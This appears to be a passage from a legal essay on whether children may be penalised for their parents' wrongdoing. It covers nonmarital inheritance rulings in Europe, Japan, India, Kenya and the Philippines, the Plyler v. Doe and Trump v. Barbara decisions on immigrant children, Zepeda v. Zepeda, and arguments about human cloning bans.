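In 2011 a chamber of seven Strasbourg judges ruled for France by five votes to two, because the Act protected rights that the other heirs had held for years. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that rehears important cases, unanimously disagreed in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Fabris v. France* (2013). It accepted legal certainty as a legitimate aim but thought the half-brother and half-sister had little certainty to protect. They had known about Fabris since at least 1983, and he had claimed within the five years after the parent's death that the law allowed any child left out of such a deed.

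The Grand Chamber's best point was that a marital child left out of the deed could have brought the same lawsuit and won, even though the deed would have been just as old and the other heirs would have relied on it just as much. France was therefore protecting settled estates only when the claimant was born outside marriage.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Vermeire*, since in both cases national law treated the property as divided on the day of death. The best distinction is that Vermeire's grandmother died before *Marckx*, when her family had every reason to trust the old law, whereas Fabris's mother died fifteen years after that judgment.

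An unequal division of an estate still stands once all the heirs have completed and accepted it. In *E.S. v. France* (2009), the Strasbourg judges rejected the complaint of a child of adultery whose family had finished dividing an estate in 1996, saying that he had freely accepted the division. That is harsh, because an heir who accepts a reduced share when the law offers him no more has little choice. The judges had recognised this in *Inze*, where they let the applicant complain despite his settlement because he had accepted it only as "the lesser of two evils".

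### Article 2(2) of the Convention on the Rights of the Child

The judges in *Mazurek* also cited the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which came into force in September 1990. Article 2(1) forbids discrimination on grounds that include "birth or other status", whether the status is the child's or a parent's. Article 2(2), which is closer to the reasoning of *Weber*, requires states to protect children from "all forms of discrimination or punishment" based on the "status, activities, expressed opinions, or beliefs" of their parents, guardians or relatives.

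The word "activities" in Article 2(2) extends the rule beyond marriage to anything a parent does. The article makes no exception for punishments that work, so a state could not defend one by showing that it deterred other parents. In this respect, the rule follows the responsibility argument and does not depend on the ineffectiveness argument.

The Convention, however, generally protects people under 18, and most disputes over inheritance involve adults. Mazurek was in his late forties when his mother died, a month before the Convention came into force, so in his case it could only be evidence of changing standards. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it.

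### Japan's half share

Japan's Civil Code gave a nonmarital child half the share of a marital child. The French rule was slightly harsher. It gave a nonmarital child half of an equal share and the other half to the marital children. With *m* marital and *k* nonmarital children, each nonmarital child received 1/(2*m* + *k*) of the children's portion in Japan and 1/(2*m* + 2*k*) in France.

| Marital children | Nonmarital children | Each nonmarital child, Japan | Each marital child, Japan | Each nonmarital child, France | Each marital child, France |
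|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

Japan's Supreme Court had upheld the rule in 1995. It reasoned that the half share respected legal marriage while still guaranteeing nonmarital children something, and that a parent could change the result by will. A government advisory council recommended equal shares in 1996. According to Primerus' *Recent Developments Concerning The Inheritance Rights Of Out-Of-Wedlock Children*, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party rejected the proposal because it feared for traditional family values and thought equality might encourage adultery.

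In 2013, the Supreme Court of Japan's unanimous decision *2012 (Ku) 984* found the rule unconstitutional in the case of a person who had died in July 2001. The judges listed many changes since parliament had last approved the rule in 1947, including more varied families, equal inheritance shares in Europe and America, and repeated criticism from United Nations committees. They said that no single change was decisive, but that together the changes had made it impermissible to disadvantage children over something they "had no choice or chance to correct".

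The main counter-argument was that Japanese people still respected legal marriage. Only about 2.2 per cent of children born in 2011 were born outside marriage, and couples often seemed to register their marriage because of a first pregnancy. The judges replied that neither public attitudes nor the number of such children directly settled whether the law violated their rights. That principle is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with a decision that relied so heavily on changes in attitudes and families. The children had no more choice about their birth in 1947 or 1995 than in 2001, so their innocence cannot explain why the rule became unconstitutional only later.

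The low birth figure also does not show that the half share deterred anyone, because nonmarital births had been rising since about 1980 while the rule stayed the same.

Justice Kiyoko Okabe, who agreed with the result, took the other side's case more seriously than her colleagues did. On the traditional view, a husband, wife and children build up the family's property through years of work and mutual help, so the children of the marriage have a better claim to it. She thought it understandable that such a family would resent equal shares. But she noted that most nonmarital children cannot join in that work, even if they want to. Her reply shows that contribution is a poor reason to penalise the child, even if the marital family did contribute more.

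The Supreme Court of Japan also said that, for other estates, final court decisions and agreements reached since July 2001 would stand, but heirs who had not yet settled would divide the property equally. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, records that parliament deleted the half-share rule on 5 December 2013.

### Void marriages in India

Indian law has separate rules for the children of a void marriage, which the law treats as never having existed, for instance because the husband already had a wife. The Hindu Marriage Act declares these children legitimate but gives them rights only in their parents' property. Much Hindu family property belongs jointly to several relatives, some of whom acquire an interest at birth. Earlier rulings had therefore allowed these children to claim only what a parent owned separately.

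In *Revanasiddappa v. Mallikarjun* (2023), the Supreme Court of India gave children of void marriages a limited right to inherit joint family property. When a member of a joint family dies, the law treats the family as if it had divided its property just before the death. The court held that the share the dead parent would have received counts as the parent's own property, so a child of a void marriage can inherit from it. But the child does not become a joint owner at birth and cannot inherit from the parent's relatives.

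Suppose a widowed father and his marital son own a house jointly, and the father has another child from a void marriage. When he dies, the imaginary division gives half the house to the father and half to the son. The two children then share the father's half equally, so the marital son ends up with three-quarters of the house and the other child with a quarter. These are the same proportions as in *Mazurek*, although Indian law treats both children as legitimate.

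Two judges who considered the case in 2011 wanted to go further, arguing that the child was innocent and that the law should view the birth independently of the parents' relationship. The argument against them rested partly on the wording of the Act, which gives the child rights only in the parents' property, and partly on the rights of the other joint owners, who are no more to blame for the parent's misconduct than the child is.

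The Act helps only children whose parents went through some form of marriage. If the parents never did, the national Hindu Succession Act still treats the child as related to the mother but not to the father.

### A Muslim father's estate in Kenya

Salim Juma Hakeem Kitendo, a Muslim, died without a will in 2015. Fatuma Athman Abud Faraj, who had married him in 2006 and had four children with him, argued that under Islamic law his children by two other women could not inherit. One of them, Ruth Mwawasi, had lived with him from 2000 and had three children by him before they married in 2011. The other had a son with him, but the courts held their marriage void because she already had a husband.

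Faraj had a stronger legal argument than Austria, France or Japan had offered. Kenya's constitution guarantees equality, but Article 24(4) qualifies that guarantee "to the extent strictly necessary" for the Kadhis' courts to apply Muslim law to questions of marriage, divorce and inheritance among Muslims. Under a separate statute, Muslim law governs a dead Muslim's estate. Faraj, who represented herself, argued that the constitution's drafters had made this exception deliberately and judges had no power to rewrite it.

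The Supreme Court of Kenya rejected the appeal in *Fatuma Athman Abud Faraj v Ruth Faith Mwawasi* on 30 June 2025. The judges read "strictly necessary" as a proportionality test, under which a departure from equality must pursue a legitimate aim, use the mildest suitable means available, and bring benefits that outweigh the harm. They found no reasonable justification for denying children an inheritance because of their parents' alleged "sins". They also relied on every Kenyan child's constitutional right to care from both parents, married or not, and on a 2018 decision of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights against a Malian law that gave nonmarital children no right to inherit.

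The judges set out the stages of the test but did not say what purpose the Islamic rule served, so they never weighed that purpose against the harm. They also adopted a suggestion by the constitutional lawyer Christina Murray that Article 24(4) might permit no more inequality than the constitution's general clause on limiting rights already does. If so, it is hard to see what the exception adds. The title of the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kenya’s Supreme Court Balances Islamic Law and Equality in Landmark Inheritance Ruling* describes the ruling as a balance, but the judges considered little in favour of the Islamic rule.

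The judges could have decided the case on a narrower ground, because Article 24(4) covers only cases before the Kadhis' courts and this one had moved to the High Court. They noted the point but did not rest their decision on it. That ground would have left religious courts free to apply their own rule, so a child's rights would have depended on where somebody filed the case.

Many Muslims objected to the ruling. Some complained that it subordinates Islamic law to secular doctrine and infringes their freedom to practise their religion (Ochami, 2025, *Supreme Court ruling stirs Muslim outrage*). Religious leaders in Mombasa said it undermined the Kadhis' courts (Switch TV, *Muslim Clerics Reject Supreme Court Inheritance Ruling, Demand Protection of Islamic Law*).

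Mwawasi's lawyers had answered from within Islam, arguing that justice and kindness are at the heart of Muslim law and that its scholars have always adapted it to new conditions. Secular judges are poorly placed to decide whether that is the right reading of the Quran, but they can decide the narrower question of whether the state should enforce a religious rule against children who did nothing to bring themselves under it. Believers remain free to think the children should not inherit, but the state no longer helps exclude them.

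The ruling also described the children as "beneficiaries and/or dependants" and sent the case back to the High Court to decide the size of each share.

### Malta and the Philippines

In a survey that the European Court of Human Rights cited in *Fabris* (2013), 40 of 42 European states gave children the same inheritance rights whether or not their parents were married. Malta kept some differences, and Andorra clearly treated nonmarital children worse.

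Equal inheritance rights do not help a child who has no legal parent to inherit from. In July 2026, a Maltese case left a child without a legal father despite DNA evidence. A DNA test can identify a child's biological father, but the law of affiliation determines whether he is the legal father. The child's position is therefore closer to that of Alexandra Marckx, who had no legal mother for her first thirteen days, than to that of Claude Mazurek, who inherited a reduced share.

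As of late 2026, the Philippine Family Code still reserves for each nonmarital child half the share of an estate that it reserves for a marital child. Under Article 992 of the Civil Code, if there is no will, a nonmarital child also cannot inherit from the marital children and relatives of either parent, and they cannot inherit from the child. Filipino lawyers call this rule the "iron curtain". The traditional explanation was that the two sides of the family presumably resented each other, so the law should keep their property apart.

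In *Aquino v. Aquino* (2021), the Philippine Supreme Court partly relaxed the "iron curtain" rule against inheritance between nonmarital children and their parents' marital relatives. Amadea Angela Aquino claimed a share of her grandfather's estate. Her father had died before she was born, and she said he had planned to marry her mother. The court rejected the assumption that families always resent nonmarital children, and held that such a child can inherit from a grandparent in a dead parent's place. It sent the case back so she could try to prove her parentage with DNA evidence.

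The judges did this by reinterpreting Article 992 rather than striking it down, so the bar still separates nonmarital children from relatives such as aunts, uncles and marital half-siblings. The old assumption about resentment is no more reliable for those relationships, since an aunt may have raised the child and a grandfather may have refused to meet her. The judges also used "nonmarital" instead of "illegitimate", but the Family Code kept both the older word and the half share.

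## Plyler v. Doe and Trump v. Barbara: children whose parents broke immigration law

Most of the parents in the inheritance cases had not broken any law that anyone enforced. But entering the United States without permission is a crime, and children who come with their parents are also in the country unlawfully. When Texas tried to keep these children out of its free schools, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the argument in *Weber* applied to them.

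### School fees in Tyler, Texas

In May 1975 Texas stopped paying school districts to teach children who had not been "legally admitted" to the United States, and let the districts turn them away. The school district in Tyler, in the east of the state, kept teaching them for free until July 1977, when it began charging full tuition. Children of Mexican origin who could not prove legal entry sued that September.

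The children won *Plyler v. Doe* (1982) in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. Texas first argued that the Equal Protection Clause did not cover them, because it protects people "within" a state's "jurisdiction" and they had no right to be there. Justice William Brennan answered for the majority that anyone who has to obey a state's laws is within its jurisdiction until they leave or the government removes them. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed on this point in his dissent.

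### How Brennan used *Weber*

Brennan wrote that people who enter the country "by stealth" should be prepared to bear the consequences, including deportation. But their children, he reasoned, could not control what their parents did or change their own status. He then quoted the closing passage of *Weber*, in which Powell had called it unjust and ineffectual to penalise a child to deter the parent.

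Brennan stated the moral half of that passage more firmly than Powell had. He wrote that controlling adults by acting against their children would not fit "fundamental conceptions of justice", even if a state found it expedient.

Brennan dealt with deterrence separately, and unlike Powell he had evidence. Trial judges had heard testimony that immigrants came to Texas for jobs and hardly any came for the schools. One judge called tuition fees a "ludicrously ineffectual" way to limit illegal immigration, and Brennan agreed, at least compared with a ban on employing the parents.

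Burger thought it unrealistic to say that schools had no influence. A man looking for work might come alone if his children could not go to school in Texas, and bring them if they could. This is plausible, and it gets some support from the trial judge's finding in the Tyler case that the law mainly affected whole families who had settled permanently. But nobody had measured the effect, and the same judge found that the law had neither the purpose nor the effect of keeping illegal immigrants out of Texas.

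### The child's own status

Lisa Weber broke no law by being born, but an undocumented child is herself liable to deportation for as long as she stays. Brennan admitted that this made a difference. He wrote that undocumented status could be relevant to legitimate laws and was not absolutely fixed, since it resulted from a deliberate and unlawful act. He said only that children have "little control" over it.

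Burger called the comparison with illegitimacy "grossly misleading". He argued that Texas had classified these children by their own unlawful presence, not by their parents' conduct. Some of them had siblings born in the United States, who went to school free even though their parents had broken the same law.

The siblings show that Texas was not penalising every child of an illegal immigrant, but not that the excluded children were responsible for anything. One child was born before the parents crossed the border and another after, and neither had any say in that. Powell, who had written *Weber*, conceded in a concurring opinion that the analogy was "not perfect", but he thought it still applied because a parent's violation of the law had given these children their status.

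Burger's harder question was why a child's innocence prevented Texas from denying her an education but did not prevent the federal government from deporting her. Many children would lose more by being sent to a country they barely remember than by missing school. The majority never suggested that innocence was a defence to deportation.

The best answer is that deportation enforces the immigration rule itself, because it ends the unlawful presence. Keeping a child out of school doesn't end her unlawful presence, and it adds an extra burden. That distinction is real, but it gives the innocent child much less protection than Brennan's language might suggest, because her innocence protects her from extra burdens while she is in the country but gives her no right to stay.

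Burger also pointed out that laws constantly treat people differently because of things they cannot control, such as illness or where they live. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Court had let Texas fund schools unequally, although no child chooses a school district. Powell, who had also written that decision, replied that in *Rodriguez* Texas had not singled out any group of children because of their parents' status or deprived any child of schooling altogether.

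### Why the ruling was narrow

The majority refused to treat undocumented immigrants as a "suspect class", a group whose unequal treatment triggers strict scrutiny. Brennan noted that entry into this group was usually voluntary and was itself a crime. He also accepted that the Constitution contains no fundamental right to education. Those two concessions would normally have left only rational basis review, and Texas would have had a good chance of winning by saying it wanted to save money.

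Brennan instead considered the two points together. The law imposed a "lifetime hardship" on children who were not accountable for their status, because someone who never learns to read is at a disadvantage every day. Texas therefore had to show that the law served some substantial goal. Besides deterrence, it offered two:

- **Better schools for everyone else.** State and federal funding depended mainly on how many pupils a district enrolled, so excluding some would not necessarily improve the teaching of the rest. Undocumented children also cost about as much to teach as immigrant children who were there legally.
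- **The children might leave Texas and take their education with them.** The state cannot be sure that any child will stay. Many of these would, and an expert witness estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of the legal immigrant workers of the time had once been there illegally.

The five justices in the majority disagreed about how much the decision depended on the importance of schooling. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought education was a fundamental interest. Justice Harry Blackmun thought it was crucial because a state that denies a group all schooling creates a permanent lower class, much as it would by denying them the vote. Powell put more weight on the children's innocence, and added in a footnote that denying them welfare would also be an impermissible penalty. Burger read the majority opinion as implying that denying them welfare would be permissible. According to an encyclopedia entry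 on the case, *Plyler v. Doe*, the severe penalty on children for their parents' misconduct was the ground that all five justices could accept.

The two reasons for the ruling apply to different people. Powell wrote that a teenager old enough to be responsible, who crossed the border alone, would present a different case. He was right if the ruling rests on innocence, but not if it rests on the harm of growing up illiterate, because that teenager needs school as much as anyone.

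Burger said that it was wrong to create a group of illiterate people and that he would not have voted for the Texas policy as a legislator. But he thought a state could rationally decide to spend limited money on people who were there lawfully, as Congress had done when it excluded illegal immigrants from food stamps and other programmes. He thought the majority had combined two incomplete arguments to reach a result it liked, and that the decision would probably "stand for little beyond the results" in these cases.

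### Refusals to extend *Plyler*

That prediction has held up well. A year later, in *Martinez v. Bynum* (1983), the Court considered the case of Roberto Morales, an American citizen by his birth in Texas. His parents lived in Mexico and had sent him to live with his sister in Texas so that he could go to school there. Texas let districts refuse free schooling to a child who lived apart from his parents mainly for that purpose. The Court upheld the rule as a genuine test of residence, which *Plyler* had expressly allowed, even though Roberto, like the children in Tyler, had no control over where his parents lived.

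In *Kadrmas v. Dickinson Public Schools* (1988), a poor family in North Dakota challenged a fee for the school bus. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had dissented in *Plyler*, wrote for a majority of five that the Court had never extended *Plyler* beyond its "unique circumstances". She said the family's daughter was in a different position because the state was not penalising her for her parents' illegal conduct. The argument about parental fault that had helped the children in Tyler therefore made *Plyler* less useful to a child who was merely poor.

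Some states want the Court to overrule *Plyler*. In April 2025 the Tennessee Senate passed a bill that would have let school districts charge undocumented children tuition or turn them away. Its sponsors said they wanted a test case. The House set its version aside that spring over fears that the state would lose federal school funding.

### What innocence implies about the parents

Brennan argues that the children deserve protection because, unlike their parents, they did nothing wrong. Critics object that every appeal to a child's innocence suggests that somebody else deserves the penalty. Some young immigrants who campaigned for the DREAM Act, a proposed law to give legal status to people brought to the country as children, stopped saying that they were there "through no fault of their own" because they did not want to win by blaming their parents. Mayeri makes a similar complaint about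 the cases on nonmarital children.

Calling a child blameless doesn't strictly imply any view about the parents. Brennan could have stopped there, but he added that the parents should bear the consequences, perhaps because he needed Powell's vote.

The objection is stronger as a point about consequences. Parents and children usually share a household, so a penalty on the parents usually hurts the children too. Krause and his colleagues had conceded this about fines and prison in *Levy*, and Burger observed that even American-born children suffer when the government deports their parents. Arguing that the penalty should fall on the parent instead may therefore not protect the child very well. That protection also weakens as the child grows up. A court could say that a 25-year-old whose parents brought her to Texas at three is now choosing to stay.

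*Plyler* contains another argument that does not depend on the parents' guilt. Brennan described a "shadow population" of millions whom lax enforcement had let in and employers welcomed as cheap labour. He warned that they could become a permanent caste, and wrote that the Equal Protection Clause was meant to abolish laws that create castes. That reasoning also applies to the adults, which may be why he did not press it.

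### *Trump v. Barbara*

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that denied citizenship to children born in the United States if their mother was in the country unlawfully, or lawfully but temporarily, for instance as a tourist. The order made an exception if the father was a citizen or a lawful permanent resident, so proof of paternity would have mattered again, as it had for Robert Lalli.

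The Fourteenth Amendment makes citizens of all persons born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". The government argued that this phrase excluded the children covered by the order. In *Trump v. Barbara*, decided on 30 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held the order unlawful, and five of them held that it violated the Constitution.

| Opinion | Would the order stand? | What decides whether the child is a citizen |
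|---|---|---|
| Roberts, with Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson | No | Birth on American soil and under American law |
| Kavanaugh | No, but only because of a statute that Congress could change | The Constitution allows exceptions for foreign parents who are there unlawfully or temporarily |
| Thomas, with Gorsuch | Yes, in many cases | Whether the parents' permanent home is in the United States |
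| Alito | Yes | Whether the child owes allegiance only to the United States at birth |

Chief Justice John Roberts relied on text and history. Under English common law, a child born in the king's territory was his subject, even if the mother was a foreigner who left the next day. This held even if the parents had no right to be there. English law once ordered Roma people to leave the country or face imprisonment or even death, yet their children born in England were natural-born subjects. Roberts took this from Blackstone. Unlike inheritance, allegiance to the king depended on where the child was born rather than on the parents' marriage.

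American states kept the common-law rule of citizenship by birth after independence. The Supreme Court departed from it in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), holding that the descendants of slaves could not be citizens, and the Fourteenth Amendment reversed that decision in 1868. In *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), a case about a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents, the Court adopted the common-law rule. In *Trump v. Barbara*, Roberts read "jurisdiction" in the amendment as the power to govern. The exceptions are people over whom the United States had given up part of that power, such as foreign diplomats and, in the nineteenth century, members of Indian tribes. An illegal immigrant has no such exemption, and neither does her baby.

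This reasoning does not depend on the child being blameless. Roberts cited neither *Weber* nor *Plyler*. He noted that words such as "mother", "father" and "lawful" appear in the executive order but not in the Citizenship Clause, and explained that "they did not matter". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued separately that the amendment's framers meant to abolish caste for everyone, not only for freed slaves. Her argument is closer to Brennan's unused argument than to his main one.

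### The parents' conduct in the other opinions

In *Barbara*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the order broke a 1940 law, which Congress re-enacted in 1952, because Congress had copied the amendment's wording when everyone understood it to cover these children. But he disagreed with the majority about the Constitution, and there he did raise the parents' fault. He argued that large-scale illegal immigration began only after 1868, and that the people who wrote the amendment would not have wanted to reward foreigners who broke immigration law over those who obeyed it and had their children at home.

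This compares the two sets of parents fairly, but it is the child who becomes a citizen, and the law-abiding couple's child has done no more to earn citizenship than the other couple's. Roberts could have made this point, but he replied instead that Kavanaugh's theory could not explain *Wong Kim Ark*, where the child's parents were not citizens either.

Justice Samuel Alito (2026), in *Trump v. Barbara*, called the decision a "serious mistake" and objected that it covered the children of "birth tourists", women who come only to give birth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), he also warned that it preserved a "powerful incentive" to enter or stay illegally. This deterrence argument is more plausible here than in *Weber*, because citizenship is worth far more than a share of workers' compensation, and a woman who travels to another country to give birth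 has plainly considered her child's citizenship.

Alito would also have made an exception for children whose parents had done everything in their power to become Americans. A child's citizenship would then depend on how hard the parents had tried, which is wrong under the responsibility argument.

Justice Clarence Thomas's test for citizenship was the parents' domicile, or permanent home, which only loosely matches whether they did anything wrong. A tourist who obeys every rule has her home elsewhere, so her child would not be a citizen. But a couple who crossed the border illegally 20 years ago may have no other home, so Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Thomas, questioned whether the order could lawfully apply to their child.

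### An argument about fault or a rule about belonging

The American-born siblings of the children in Tyler show how the two kinds of protection differ. Texas had no ground to exclude them because they were citizens, so they could attend school in 1977 without proving that they were innocent, that illiteracy would harm them or that fees would fail to deter anyone. Their siblings born abroad won by one vote after five years of litigation, and might have lost to a state with better evidence or a less drastic penalty.

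A rule about who belongs also does not expire. A citizen by birth is still a citizen at 25, whatever she has done since, and the government cannot deport her. Her citizenship does not depend on whether her parents were guilty or innocent. If the order had stood, many babies born to undocumented parents would have had to rely on *Plyler* for their schooling while Tennessee's senators were trying to get rid of it.

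But a rule based on birthplace does not protect children born elsewhere. A baby whose parents carry her across the Rio Grande at a week old is as blameless as one born in Texas, but the Citizenship Clause does not make her a citizen. The argument that children should not be penalized for their parents' conduct can still cover her, because it does not depend on whether she belongs. Tests of belonging can also exclude people born in the country, as the one in *Dred Scott* did.

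Fixed rules also depend on a majority to uphold them. *Settled Again*, published by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, calls the ruling in *Barbara* durable because the five justices behind it did not hedge. *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship* stresses that the constitutional principle survived by a single vote. Both are right. According to the Congressional Research Service, while the ruling stands, opponents would need a constitutional amendment to override it, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. If one of the five had joined Kavanaugh instead, an ordinary statute might have been enough.

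## People who exist because a rule was broken: Zepeda v. Zepeda, cloning bans and gene-edited children

The children in Tyler would have existed whether or not their parents broke immigration law, but the plaintiff in the Illinois Appellate Court case *Zepeda v. Zepeda* (1963) existed only because of the wrong he sued over. Louis Zepeda had persuaded a woman to sleep with him by promising to marry her, without telling her he was already married. Their son Joseph, still an infant, sued Louis through an adult representative for causing him to be born an "adulterine bastard".

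Joseph wanted damages for the stigma and for the loss of a normal home, a legal father, and the right to inherit from his father and his father's relatives. Louis did not contest the appeal, so Joseph's lawyer suggested that the court ask Max Rheinstein, a family law expert, to argue the other side. Rheinstein told the judges that apparently nobody had ever brought such a claim in Illinois or any other common-law or civil-law jurisdiction.

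### A wrong without a remedy

The judges accepted more of the claim than they needed to. They held that Louis had committed a tort, a wrong for which the victim can normally sue, because he knew he could not marry the mother and went ahead without regard for what would happen to a child.

The judges did not think it mattered that Joseph had not yet been conceived. If a manufacturer carelessly makes a space heater and it burns a child conceived years later, the child can still sue. The judges also relied on an 1887 New York case, *Piper v. Hoard*. John Hoard had secretly acquired a man's share of a farm, which would pass to the man's brother if the man died childless. To prevent this, Hoard persuaded a woman to marry the man by telling her that their heir would get the land. The couple's daughter later sued Hoard for the farm and won.

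The judges rejected several of Joseph's complaints. He could not sue over the lack of a normal home, because a marital child cannot sue his parents for an unhappy home or a divorce. But they thought it "pure fiction" to say he had suffered no injury. By then, Illinois required fathers to support nonmarital children and let these children inherit from their mothers. It also concealed their status in some public records, which the judges took as an admission of how much disclosure could hurt. They concluded that no law could make such children whole.

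The judges still refused to award damages, and conceded that this might be inconsistent. They were worried about who else might sue over the circumstances of their birth, and imagined claims for being born of a certain colour, with a hereditary disease, or into a large and destitute family. They also looked ahead to sperm banks, deliberately altered genes and human life synthesised in a laboratory, and asked whether a being created that way could sue its makers. The number of possible claimants born outside marriage did not decide the matter, although Illinois had 14,262 such births in 1960 alone. The judges decided that a change this large was for the legislature.

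Some of this fear was exaggerated. Parents who pass on their skin colour have deceived nobody, and the court had found a tort only because Louis had knowingly done wrong. A rule limited to deliberate wrongdoing would have excluded most of the suits on the judges' list, though it would still have allowed a suit against a scientist who illegally altered a child's genes.

### Can Joseph complain about the act that created him?

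The Illinois Appellate Court also noticed a deeper difficulty, which was that Joseph was in essence complaining "that he was born and that he is".

Harming someone usually means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If Louis had told the truth, Joseph's mother would presumably have refused him and Joseph would never have existed, so the lie did not deprive Joseph of a better life. Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem in the 1980s. It arises whenever the same act creates a person and puts them in a bad position, as long as their life is still worth living.

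The space heater comparison doesn't fit here, because the burnt child would still have existed, unburnt, if the manufacturer had been careful. *Piper* is closer, because the daughter would probably never have been born if Hoard's lie hadn't led her parents to marry. But she could win without comparing her life with not existing, because she asked only for the farm that Hoard had said the heir would get.

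Some of Joseph's complaints can be rescued in the same way.

| What Joseph might complain about | What could have happened instead | Would Joseph exist in that case? |
|---|---|---|
| His father's lie | His father tells the truth | Probably not |
| His father's failure to legitimate him | His father divorces, marries his mother and acknowledges him | Yes |
| The bar on inheriting from his father | Illinois lets him inherit | Yes |
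| Insults about his birth | People treat him decently | Yes |

Only the first complaint faces the non-identity problem. One can still say that Louis wronged Joseph without making him worse off, perhaps because nobody should knowingly create a child who will lack something every child is owed. The judges seem to have thought something like this, but the view is controversial and makes damages very hard to calculate.

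The legal penalties are much easier to deal with. When a state disinherits a nonmarital child, it acts separately from the parents and against someone who already exists. The penalty can also be removed without affecting the child's existence. When the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Illinois's inheritance rule in *Trimble*, fourteen years after Joseph lost, nonmarital children gained a right. "You would not be here if your parents had obeyed the rules, so you have nothing to complain about" may be a reply to a child's complaint about the parents, but a legislator cannot use it to answer a complaint about the statute.

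The child never agreed to the penalty, even if, as a defender could argue, the state's advance announcement made it a condition of his birth. He also exists whether or not the state carries it out. The state's remaining reason to do so is to keep the threat credible to other parents, and the court in *Weber* condemned using a child that way.

The duty to support a child avoids the problem too. Since 1957 Illinois had put no upper limit on what a father could owe a nonmarital child, so that these children would get the same care as marital ones. A judge who orders support has to decide what the child needs, not whether the child would have been better off unborn. California's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982). It held that a girl born deaf after doctors failed to warn her parents of a hereditary condition could recover the cost of her special care and training,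 but not damages for having been born.

### Macintosh's argument against cloning bans

The distinction between the act of creation and a later penalty on the person created is harder to apply when the law forbids making a certain kind of person at all. Such a person would exist to complain only if somebody broke the ban, and might then object to the ban itself.

The law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh makes that argument. To clone a person, a scientist would take the nucleus of a body cell, put it into an egg whose nucleus had been removed, and let the embryo develop in a woman's womb. The child would be something like a much younger identical twin of the person who supplied the cell. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a human clone, but several American states prohibit human cloning.

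Macintosh (2005), in *Illegal Beings*, expected infertile couples and others to use cloning once it became possible, even if they had to break the law. She argued that the usual objections to cloning are false or exaggerated and rely on stereotypes, such as the idea that clones would lack individuality. In her view, a ban based on such objections brands the clones who are born anyway as subhuman and unworthy of existence.

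She calls this policy "existential segregation", an attempt to keep a disfavoured class of people from existing. Her main precedent is the American laws against interracial marriage, which legislators passed partly to prevent the birth of mixed-race children. As Macintosh (2009) points out in *The Costs of Anticloning Laws Outweigh Their Benefits*, those laws also denied mixed-race children legitimacy and its benefits, which connects her comparison to the law of illegitimacy. She counts the harm to "innocent children" against cloning bans, a moral appeal very close to the responsibility argument in *Weber*.

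When the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage, it relied on the couples' right to marry. The parents of clones might similarly rely on a right to privacy. Macintosh argues, more ambitiously, that cloning bans violate the Equal Protection Clause because they treat clones differently from people conceived sexually. She hoped to give future clones a strategy for challenging the bans. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar who endorsed her book, thought its most valuable contribution might be its attention to "the children whose being those laws condemn".

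The rulings on nonmarital children support only part of this. *Levy* and *Weber* protected living children but left states free to discourage births outside marriage in other ways. They would be a strong precedent for a clone whom a state had barred from inheriting, but a much weaker one for a clone trying to strike down the cloning ban itself, because that law would have prevented her from existing if it had worked.

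In an article on the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning, Macintosh does argue that clones who already exist would suffer from losing their parents to prison as well as from the stigma. Losing a parent to prison is a real harm, but the children of imprisoned burglars suffer it too, and few people conclude that burglary should be legal. That harm is a reason to punish the parents without separating the family, or to punish the scientist instead.

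Macintosh's argument about stigma depends on why the legislature passed the ban. A law can forbid a way of creating children without insulting the children. Rape is a crime, and nobody takes that to mean that people conceived by rape are subhuman. Banning cloning because the procedure would endanger women doesn't imply that clones have less worth, either. But a legislator who supports the ban because he thinks clones would be soulless copies insults every clone born later, and Macintosh is right to object.

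### What her critics answered

Steinbock's *Reproductive Cloning* (2006) concentrates on safety. Macintosh had shown that opponents of cloning misreported the story of Dolly, the sheep cloned in Scotland in 1996. According to a congressional report, 277 sheep were stillborn, miscarried or dead before Dolly, but 277 was the number of eggs the scientists had used. None of the attempts with adult cells in that experiment ended in a miscarriage.

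Steinbock accepts that Dolly's case may have been misreported but says that cloning across many species still produced far more failures than normal births. Most losses in ordinary pregnancies happen in the first three months, whereas clones died throughout pregnancy and shortly after birth. Late losses are more distressing and more dangerous for the mother. However, Steinbock discounts the fear that clones would age prematurely, and she notes that a safety argument applies only while the danger remains.

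A cloning ban cannot make life better for a clone who would have been born with a defective heart, because it would prevent that child from existing. This is the non-identity problem, and it does not apply to the woman who would carry the pregnancy. She exists either way, so a ban can protect her. Her safety is therefore a firmer reason for a ban than the child's, and it does not imply anything insulting about clones.

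A review in the Human Rights Law Review, *Book review* (2007), praised Macintosh's book as original and thought-provoking but found problems in the details that raised serious questions about whether anyone could put its argument into practice.

### Banning the act and protecting the child

The law can also ban cloning and still protect clones. Zelony (2005), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, takes no position on whether cloning should be legal, but argues that any treaty against it should guarantee clones the same human rights as everyone else, even if they were created illegally.

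Zelony worried that the drafters had left room for doubt about who counts as human. Costa Rica's proposal, the most detailed before the United Nations, did not define "human being" and called the product of cloning a "living organism". Costa Rica probably chose those words to cover embryos, but an official might later use them to deny that a cloned baby was human. Zelony imagines a "Dr. Unscrupulous" who illegally clones himself and goes to prison. An official sent to destroy the laboratory finds a sick baby there and has it killed to save trouble and money. In March 2005 the General Assembly voted 84 to 34 for a declaration that was ambiguous and not binding.

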